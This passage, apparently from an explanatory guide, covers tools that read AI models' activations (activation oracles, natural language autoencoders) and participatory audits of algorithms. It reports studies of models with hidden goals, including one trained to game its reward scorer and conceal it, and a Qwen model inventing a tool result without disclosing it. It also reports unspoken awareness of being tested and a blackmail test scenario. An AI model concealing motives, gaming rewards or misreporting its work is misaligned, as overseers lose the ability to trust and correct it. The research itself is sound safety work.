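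1. Run the target on a text and record its activations at some of the tokens, usually from a layer halfway through the network.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
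4. Let the oracle finish its calculation and write an answer.

The addition in step 3 follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation, v is the recorded one, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The formula stretches or shrinks v until it is as long as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the software divides v by five before adding it. The oracle never sees the original text.

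Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the target's instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" when someone had told it to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In most, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply such examples, because it contains the answers.

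### Hidden words and hidden goals

None of this training involved secrets. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles could still uncover secrets, using 20 models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle received activations from a conversation that didn't contain the secret word, and had to name the word.

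The oracle succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used the models' internals. With another kind of secret, an encoded instruction that the model follows without revealing, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal technique scored 52%. On one of the study's three kinds of secret, however, a method that reads no activations did better. It gets the model to continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

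Karvonen and colleagues also looked for hidden goals. They trained six models to give bad advice on one subject (finance, extreme sports or medicine) while behaving normally on most others. They then gave the oracle the difference between the original and altered models' activations on the same harmless prompt. Another language model used the oracle's replies to guess what had changed. The guesses scored about 2 out of 5, roughly the same as with an existing technique that needs adjusting for each task. A score of 2 means the guess identified the subject, such as risky finance, but not that anything was wrong with the model.

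### Text inversion

An oracle can answer many questions correctly even if all it gets from the target's internal state is the text the target was reading. Activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. Researchers call this *text inversion*, and it makes the oracle useless to anyone who already has the text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier reader of this type on factual questions. For example, the target processes a text about the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, the reader was right 64% of the time on average. An ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text also scored 64%. With another model, Ministral, the text-only copy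 scored 68% and the reader 61%.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy scored 82% on the currency questions, compared with 79% for the reader. The activations evidently contained enough of the text that rebuilding it could explain the reader's success.

A reader can also answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues found that when the reader had knowledge the target lacked, it used that knowledge to make up answers and presented them as the target's. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found the same problem with Qwen3, a Chinese model that withholds facts about Tiananmen Square and other politically sensitive subjects. The oracle seemed to extract the censored information, but on some prompts it revealed more when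 it received no activations. The oracle was a copy of Qwen3, so it already had the information, and its extra training had apparently weakened the censorship.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out text inversion by training models on facts about 100 fictional people, then giving the oracles the activations from a sentence containing only a name. For the openly available models, the oracles correctly named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they were correct 35% of the time. The facts were not in the text, so the oracles did get information from the activations beyond the text itself, but their answers were usually wrong.

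Jakkli and colleagues designed a stricter test using puzzles with missing information. One version of a puzzle gives the target a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gives only its area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the target's reasoning on both versions. The target's internal state should have differed between versions even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

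### Vague answers, false details and a partial defence

An oracle often answers open questions in terms too general to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of 77 answers about the target's reasoning as vague or generic. When they asked for something specific, the oracle tended to make things up. For example, it kept giving 10 and 12 when asked to predict the target's answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written it, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. The oracle did better at detecting interference with the target's activations. When the researchers pushed them slightly towards the idea of pirates, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the target's writing.

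*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the oracles' poor scores come from how people measured them. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% when the target is pandering to a user and 10% when it isn't. Its probabilities separate the two kinds of case perfectly, but it will always answer "No", so it will be right only half the time if the cases are evenly split. On a test for pandering, the original oracle scored 0.50 on accuracy but 0.83 on *AUC*. AUC is the chance that the oracle gives "Yes" a higher probability in a randomly chosen case with pandering than in a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

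This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who already reported AUCs for pandering. These were 0.60 for detecting it and 0.55 for predicting which answer the target would give. The 0.60 is imprecise, though, because the pandering test had only 20 prompts. The defence is also little help to someone who types a question and sees only the word "No".

Bauer and colleagues also changed the oracle's training. Their most effective change was a new set of questions about what the target would write later in its reasoning, chosen so that the oracle could not work out the answers from the preceding text alone. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score for avoiding false statements from 68.8% to 84.6%. Its answers also became more specific, though the researchers say it still hallucinates frequently.

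Repeating the question can filter out many errors. Bauer and colleagues put each question about a secret word to the oracle ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, a method called *consensus sampling*. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. (Karvonen's 21% came from a different set-up, in which the oracle read the whole prompt instead of one token.) The consensus rule kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were right. For 1,000 questions, this means:

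| | Answers given | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every single answer | 1,000 | 466 | 534 | 0 |
| Require eight of ten to agree | 194 | 183 | 11 | 806 |

The rule removes nearly all the wrong answers but leaves four in five questions unanswered. A single answer would have been right for roughly 280 of those questions.

Bauer and colleagues report these figures only for secret words, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. Consensus also can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time. If the oracle answers "No" to every question, its answers will always agree, even when "No" is wrong.

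### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training examples with known answers, but for most activations nobody knows what the right description would be. Researchers at Anthropic found a way to train a reader without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models, both of which start as copies of the target:

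- The *activation verbalizer*, AV, turns an activation h into a text z of several short paragraphs.
- The *activation reconstructor*, AR, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training reduces the average reconstruction error, or *loss*:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The software calculates the error by subtracting each number in the rebuilt activation from the corresponding number in the original, squaring the differences and adding them up. If an activation of just two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), comes back as (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that lead to the smallest error. The reconstructor improves at the same time by training on the verbalizer's descriptions.

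An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus many passages that broke off partway and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The summaries were one model's guesses about what goes on inside another, and the researchers acknowledge that training on them introduces unknown biases.

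They measure progress by the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − L ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After training on summaries, the score is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Training to reduce the loss raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the squared error is 20% to 40% of the error from always returning the average.

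The loss rewards any text that lets the reconstructor find the right activation, even if the text is false or unreadable. People can also identify things with false descriptions. For example, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water. The main objection Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, and that the text could still be wrong about what the activation does.

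In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model used explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to choose between a true account of an activation and an alternative. When the alternative described a different activation, the monitor chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one to four false claims, it chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users still judge these explanations mainly by their reconstruction score.

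### The model that answered in Russian

NLAs can still lead investigators to something they can verify. While Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. One replied in Russian to a user who had written entirely in English.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on successive tokens, its text referred to Russian before the word "vodka", a possible trigger, appeared in the message. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, not English. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

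The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, they counted how often the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply and other foreign languages. Mentions of the reply's language appeared persistently, well before the model began to answer, while mentions of the others stayed near zero. If the NLA had been naming languages at random, the counts would have been similar.

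Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the model had learned from faulty training examples to search so hard for a user's "real" language. They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in these examples into English and mistakenly left the answers in the original language. A model trained on them would learn to look for faint signs of the user's native language and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples that matched.

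The faulty examples exist whether or not each explanation was accurate, so this is good evidence that NLAs can suggest useful hypotheses. It doesn't quite prove that these examples caused the behaviour, which would require retraining the model without them. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), goes further than the paper and says that the data caused the behaviour.

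An oracle might not have helped here, because nobody would have thought to ask it whether the model had inferred that the user was Russian. If somebody had asked, a "yes" would have been weaker evidence, because the question suggests the answer.

### Editing the description to change the output

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation and putting the result back into the model should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. The NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the next line.

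The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break, a technique called *steering*. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other results were odd, including a line about a mouse in the house of a cat.

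The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit added no numbers to the text. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

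Successful steering is evidence for the part of the explanation that someone edited. It doesn't support the other sentences around it.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model might also represent that suspicion internally without writing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In the conversation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show, it declines without mentioning a test, but the NLA's text includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

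Anthropic ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversations in which at least one explanation indicated that the model was aware of being tested. It reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned being tested in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

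These percentages depend heavily on the rule for flagging a conversation. Each conversation gets 50 explanations, so an NLA that wrongly suggested a test in one explanation per thousand would flag about 5% of conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, their measure showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage.

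Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to sound more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 tests they tried. The same would happen if the NLA merely reconstructed the prompt and inferred from its wording that it was a test. Steering gives better evidence because it changes the activations directly. Pushing them towards a state associated with being tested raised the measure on all six tests tried, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The direction of the effect was the same even where the model never mentioned a test.

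NLAs have also helped uncover a hidden motive. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it expected the scoring program in its training to rate highly, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals.

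### Which statements to believe

NLA explanations often include details that are plainly false. One explanation of the carrot poem quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to check such claims against the original passages. They found that statements about the theme of a passage were right more often than statements about names or quotations. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA might get the dynasty right but name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

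Both patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. No one knows whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, the claims that matter most to someone investigating a model.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the false details by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the text vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event offering gift cards from Cornell as a prize, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Using the reward only for a short period at the end of training improved accuracy without making the text much vaguer. But the reward did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them.

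They also found evidence that NLAs do more than repeat the text. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was given only the text and did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An investigator who has the text might therefore learn more by showing it to a better model.

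In another test, Qwen had a clerical task with a broken tool and invented the missing result without disclosing this. Some NLA explanations of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". The method wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest conversations, but its ability to catch invented results varied greatly between trained NLAs.

NLAs are much less help in finding out why a model gave an answer. In their later study of real conversations, Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether editing a prompt would change the target's behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it had the output of NLAs or other activation tools than when it had the conversation alone. Even when the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's text contained an explicit causal claim in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that better training didn't help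 NLAs show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Another design is meant to keep the reader from making things up by restricting the information it can use. In a *predictive concept decoder*, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, a layer first represents the activation as a small number of learned concepts, and the reader answers questions from those. An investigator can, in principle, see which concepts an answer relied on. The answer could still be wrong if the concepts leave something out or the reader draws the wrong conclusion from them.

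### What a non-specialist can do today

Anyone can try NLAs in a web browser. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of AI models, offer a public demonstration with several openly available models. Comparing the explanations with the text is a good way to learn how often they contain invented details. Activation oracles are harder to access. The post *Building better activation oracles* promised only a week of online hosting for the improved version, after which people would have to run it themselves.

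Khan can use either tool on the employer's model only if the model's weights are public or the developer cooperates, because both tools need activations. Neither works on a credit model made of decision trees, which has no activations. NLAs also take a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

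A regulator or community group is therefore more likely to receive such readings from a developer or an auditor than to produce them. It can still ask for some simple checks:

- Give an ordinary chatbot the same text and question, without activations. If it answers equally well, the activations may have added nothing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later conference version of Jakkli's study, recommends a similar check, which is to run the oracle itself without activations.
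- Include cases where the answer should be "no", and report how often the tool says "yes" to them.
- Repeat the question, reword it and reverse the order of the options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and then swaps the two, because the order can affect the reply.
- Give more weight to themes that recur at several tokens than to a name or quotation that appears once.
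- Test the claim by changing the input and running the target again.

The last check often makes it unnecessary to read the model's activations. Suppose an auditor asks an oracle whether the employer's model has registered Khan's ethnicity. A "yes" would be unsurprising, since her name is in the application, and wouldn't show that ethnicity affected the recommendation. A "no" might just be the oracle's default answer. Swapping her name and rerunning the model is a more direct test. Reading activations is more useful when nobody knows what to change, as with the replies in Russian.

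Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format of activation oracles could suit people without expertise in model internals. Their experiments measured whether the oracles' answers were right, not how such people would interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Bauer, Jakkli and Bazzani likewise evaluated the tools mainly with automatic scoring and language models as judges. Researchers still need to test whether lay users can tell a recurring theme from an invented detail, especially since fluent explanations led many people in He's loan experiment to give up correct answers.

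## Letting affected groups and the public run the inquiry

Besides reading a model's activations, investigators can find a cause that nobody had thought to test by asking the people who live with the model's decisions. In 2020 a student posted pictures on Twitter to illustrate a fault in a different program. Twitter's software, which cropped pictures to fit the feed, kept choosing the parts with white faces. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that Twitter had already checked this software for bias. After the student's post, the company tested it again and reported in 2021 that the crops favoured white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%, compared with an even split.

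Twitter had always had the staff and data to measure this, but users came up with the kind of picture to test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) named the practice, defining it as a process in which people detect, understand and interrogate a system's harmful behaviour through their daily use of it. It argues that users can find problems that organised audits miss, whether or not they know how the algorithm works. Its evidence comes from several real cases in which users did find something, so we can't use it to estimate how many harms users overlook.

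A *participatory audit* does the same thing on purpose. The people a system affects, rather than experts, set the standards it has to meet. This matters because an audit covers only what someone chose to test. A lender's model could pass every test for bias by race, sex and age and still refuse nearly everyone who has recently left a homeless shelter.

### From a complaint to a test

If the community group that wanted to know whether the lender should use its model ran an audit, it would go through eight steps.

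1. **Recruit.** The group invites people whom the lender refused, people it approved, and people who never applied because they expected a refusal.
2. **Explain the use.** Everyone learns what the model decides, which facts it receives, what happens after a refusal and who is running the audit.
3. **Collect suspected harms.** The group does this before showing anyone a prepared list, because a list steers people towards what is on it. One woman says she moved four times in a year to get away from a violent partner. She had always paid her bills, and the lender refused her.
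4. **Turn them into tests.** The model has no input for fleeing violence, but it does have dates for each address. The group predicts that four addresses in a year will lead to more refusals than one, with everything else equal. It decides in advance that a gap of 5 percentage points would matter.
5. **Run them.** Someone with query access submits 400 real applications in both versions. The model approves 60 people only with one address and 4 people only with four, so the gap is 56 in 400, or 14 points.
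6. **Combine the findings.** The group merges complaints about the same problem but keeps a record of who reported what. It doesn't drop a serious harm because only one person mentioned it.
7. **Report.** The lender and the regulator get the test cases, the results, the model's version and the date.
8. **Obtain a response.** The lender agreed at the start who would reply and by when. If it changes the model, the group submits the same 400 pairs again.

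The fourth step is probably the hardest. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 people whose job is to involve the public in machine-learning projects. They said it is difficult to fit what people tell them, which is messy and depends on context, into the structured data developers use. In the lender's data, "I was running away from someone" has become "four addresses". The test can show that the model penalises frequent moves, but not how many of the people penalised were escaping violence. To find that out, the group would have to ask a sample of refused applicants.

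The Eticas Foundation carries out audits with affected communities. Its procedure, set out in *Community-led AI Audits*, also includes interviews and focus groups, a map of who developed and deployed the system, and a review of the relevant law. Without the map, a group can easily send its report to a company that has no power to change the model.

### The Glasgow workshops

*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) shows which of these steps people can manage without help. It reports on workshops about two applications. One was SPARRA, which NHS Scotland uses to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other was the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's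 bonds with their caregivers.

None of the 17 participants, who included patient representatives, teachers and parents, had expertise in AI. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), they easily identified potential problems with both applications, including some that the developers didn't seem to have considered. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues add that some of the impacts were missing from existing classifications of AI harms. An auditor using one of those classifications as a checklist would have missed them.

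Participants also objected that the researchers had concentrated on risks and harms, and wanted to record benefits too. They felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system, and asked for a third option for impacts that fit neither verdict. For example, a tool that warns a doctor about a patient's risk might get some patients treated earlier but frighten others, and a "pass" or "fail" would leave out one of these effects.

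Deciding how to measure an impact was much harder for them, and they found it daunting. For example, a patient representative might fear that doctors will pay less attention to patients with low SPARRA scores. To test this, somebody has to choose a measure of attention, such as the number of appointments. They also need to know how many appointments similar patients had before doctors saw the scores, since people with low scores are healthier and would see a doctor less often anyway.

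Participants struggled with this on their own but responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of measures that others had used. For the SPARRA worry, the prompts might be "Who would be worse off?", "What would happen to them?", "Where would someone have recorded it?" and "Who should we compare them with?" Fringi concludes that people can give useful feedback on measures if they have enough support. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it doesn't show that the resulting measures would detect the harm. Examples can also narrow people's thinking, which is a reason to show the examples only after the third step.

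### When people trust the system too much

People can also miss a harm that is in front of them. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine for Wikipedia. The engine could rank results by the words they shared with the query or, using a neural network, by their meaning.

For the query "famous doctor", the researchers scored the neural method at 1 and the word-matching method at 0.09, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant results are all at the top. Participants compared the two methods, tried different controls, and then examined a ranking that the researchers had manipulated.

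Participants in the workshops raised a wide range of concerns, including how rankings represent particular groups and affect what people know. But by the time they reached the manipulated ranking, they had come to trust the neural method because of its good results. They examined its output less critically and missed manipulations.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is harmless, especially if it usually works well. Organisers can estimate how weak by planting a fault, as Rezk and colleagues did. If only 3 of 20 participants notice an obvious planted fault, the group has probably missed others. Participants in these workshops also said they couldn't audit the engine properly from its results alone. They wanted to know which documents it searched and how it ranked them, and they wanted a way to seek redress.

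### Auditing thousands of outputs from a few judgements

One person can read perhaps a few dozen outputs in a sitting, too few to show a pattern in a system that handles millions. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool called IndieLabel to address this problem. They tried it on Perspective API, a widely used program that scores online comments for toxicity so that websites can remove the worst ones.

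The user rates a small number of comments. IndieLabel then uses *collaborative filtering*, the technique that shops use to recommend films, to predict how she would rate all the others. In simplified form, the software looks for earlier raters who agreed with her on the comments she rated. If two of them gave another comment 3 and 4 out of 4 for toxicity, it predicts that she would give it 3.5. It can then show her the topics on which Perspective's scores differ most from her predicted ratings. She reads examples, decides whether there is a real problem and writes a report.

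Lam and colleagues tested this with 17 people who had no technical background. The participants found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective gave low toxicity scores to veiled forms of hate and high scores to slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

IndieLabel only predicts how a user would rate each comment, so an apparent disagreement with Perspective may be IndieLabel's error. Collaborative filtering is also likely to work worst for users whose views few earlier raters shared, and they may have the most to add. Users should therefore rate some of the disputed comments themselves before reporting them. If a user agrees with only 12 of 20 predictions, the pattern is much less certain than it appears on the screen.

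WeAudit, which Deng and colleagues described in 2025, guides people through exploring a system that generates pictures, inspecting its output, reflecting on it, reporting what they find, discussing it with others and verifying it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) explains that these activities form two connected loops, one for investigating and one for deliberating. Someone might ask for pictures of a nurse, notice that they all show women, and write this up. Other users could then try the same request and add what they see. Deng and colleagues evaluated WeAudit in a three-week study with users and then interviewed industry practitioners, because a report is only useful if a developer can act on it.

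*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* adapts this workflow so that people share the work with AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes the WeAudit team's plans for such collaboration, in which AI assists and people make the critical decisions. AI can vary a suspicious request far faster than a volunteer can. But if it also suggests what to look for, it may lead people back to harms that developers already know about, so users should write down their own suspicions first.

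### Public contests and community evaluations

Companies and charities also invite the public to attack their systems. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes to people who found biases in its cropping algorithm, a contest that *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes as Twitter's first "algorithmic bias bounty". The best-known event for language models took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make eight models produce false, biased or otherwise harmful answers. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* lists similar later projects, including one on elections and one in Tulsa.

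Contestants in such an event look for failures deliberately, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet one. A 15% success rate depends on how skilled the contestants are, how long they have and what the organisers count as success. It doesn't support a company's claim that its model is 85% safe or a critic's claim that the model fails 15% of the time. Organisers also usually set the list of targets.

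*MonitrLLM* (2026) starts from a community's own use of language models. Members contribute real conversations and say what they were trying to do and whether they felt it worked. The community can then break the results down by group and theme. Suppose tenants ask a chatbot about their rights. It might get full marks on a standard test for stating the law correctly, while the tenants report that its answers are useless because it keeps telling them to hire a lawyer. The tenants could use their records to see how often this happens and whether it happens more to people who write in a second language.

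However, a user's opinion of the outcome isn't always reliable. A tenant who gets a confident but false answer may report success and learn of the mistake only in court. The community therefore needs someone with legal knowledge to check a sample of the conversations that members rated highly.

Different communities may also need different tools. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in Hawai'i to design auditing tools around their community's concerns. It notes that researchers have done much more to support individual users as auditors than to design tools for particular communities and the harms they experience.

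### Two groups, one output

The people running an audit won't always agree. Suppose a website has 1,000 raters, 100 of whom belong to a minority, and removes any comment that more than half of the raters consider harmful. One comment contains a slur that members of the minority use affectionately about themselves. Another contains no slur but repeats an old insult about them that most outsiders don't recognise.

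| Share who call the comment harmful | 900 other raters | 100 minority raters | All 1,000 raters | The website's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment with the slur | 80% | 20% | 74% | Remove |
| Comment with the veiled insult | 10% | 90% | 18% | Keep |

Both decisions match the overall majority, and both are the opposite of what most minority raters wanted. Minority raters make up a tenth of the total, so even a unanimous vote from them can move the overall figure by only 10 points. If the two groups are given equal weight instead, each comment comes out at 50%, which looks like indecision even though each group has a clear opinion.

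Averaging over comments also hides where the disagreements fall. Suppose the two groups agree on 90 of 100 comments, and a filter follows the larger group on the other ten. The filter is 100% accurate by the overall majority's standard and 90% accurate by the minority's. But if only 12 of the 100 comments are about the minority, and those 12 include all ten disputed comments, the filter goes against most minority raters on 10 of the 12.

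Reporting the groups separately shows the conflict but doesn't settle it. The website could follow the judgement of the group a comment is about, send disputed comments to a human moderator, or let each forum set its own rule. Each option is a decision about whose judgement should count, and someone has to take responsibility for it. People within a group also disagree with each other. In this example, 20 of the 100 minority raters found the slur harmful, so the majority's view doesn't represent the whole group. If only ten minority raters had taken part, the 20% would have had a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

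Adding more raters won't resolve such disagreements if they come from people's values. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, 110 people assessed 13 systems that governments might use to make decisions. Participants considered the details of each case, but each tended to apply the same idea of fairness throughout. The study also found that recognising a bias was different from wanting developers to deal with it first. An audit should therefore ask people whether they see a harm and how urgent they think it is.

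### Volunteers, pay and power

People who volunteer for an audit are rarely typical of those the system affects. Rezk and colleagues recruited through posters and mailing lists on a university campus, and most of their participants were under 35. They chose 21 of the 32 applicants to balance age, background and motivation, but could choose only from those who had applied. The Eticas Foundation adds that crowdsourced audits create a barrier for communities that have historically lacked digital access.

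Volunteers do not have to be representative to discover a harm. One unusual volunteer is enough to discover that a model penalises people who move often, and an auditor can then measure the harm on a random sample of applicants. This second step also answers the complaint that participatory audits produce anecdotes without rates. But the audit will miss a harm that affects only people who never volunteer, so organisers should recruit through places such as shelters, unions and clinics.

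Developers often leave out people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as the applicants whom a lender's model scores. In a survey of practitioners, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that 32% said their system affected non-users, but only 11% had involved any, compared with 58% who had involved typical users.

Auditing is also work that benefits companies. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, warn that participation can mask labour. Carnegie Mellon University makes a similar point about volunteer projects modelled on Wikipedia, and says the WeAudit team is developing a way to pay contributors who lack technical training. Rezk and colleagues paid each participant £40, or £840 in total. Paying by the hour seems better than offering prizes for discoveries, because prizes leave most people unpaid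 and reward exaggeration.

Some of this work is distressing. People who audit a toxicity filter have to read abuse, and the best judges of a veiled insult are often the people it is aimed at. IndieLabel reduces the reading by having each person rate only a small share of the comments, though they still have to check examples. Organisers can also describe the material in advance, let people skip topics and give full pay to anyone who stops early. However, the filter's worst failures may be in the topics people skip. A few volunteers who have agreed to read that material, with support available, could cover those topics.

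The most serious complaint is that developers can ignore the results. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers and found that most projects asked people for their views on specific details instead of giving them power over important decisions. Similarly, the practitioners' survey found that developers mainly involved outsiders in testing prototypes (42%) or usability (41%), when it is usually too late to ask whether the system should exist. The participants in Glasgow wanted to be involved from the design stage.

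Publicity sometimes gives users power that they don't formally have. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some audits by users have led major technology companies to change or abandon algorithms, and that others have prompted lawmakers to propose new policies. But publicity favours harms that can be shown in a striking picture, such as a badly cropped photograph. A 14-point gap in loan approvals for people who move often is much harder to show in a post.

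The Eticas Foundation objects that these methods shift the burden of auditing onto individuals, who may not have the technical knowledge to build a case. It proposes that auditors work alongside the community. Even so, companies usually have no legal duty to answer a community group, although the group can complain to a regulator if it suspects a breach of the law. The group has the most influence before the audit starts, when the company still wants its cooperation. At that point it can ask for a written promise to reply to each finding by a fixed date, and for the right to publish the findings whatever the reply.
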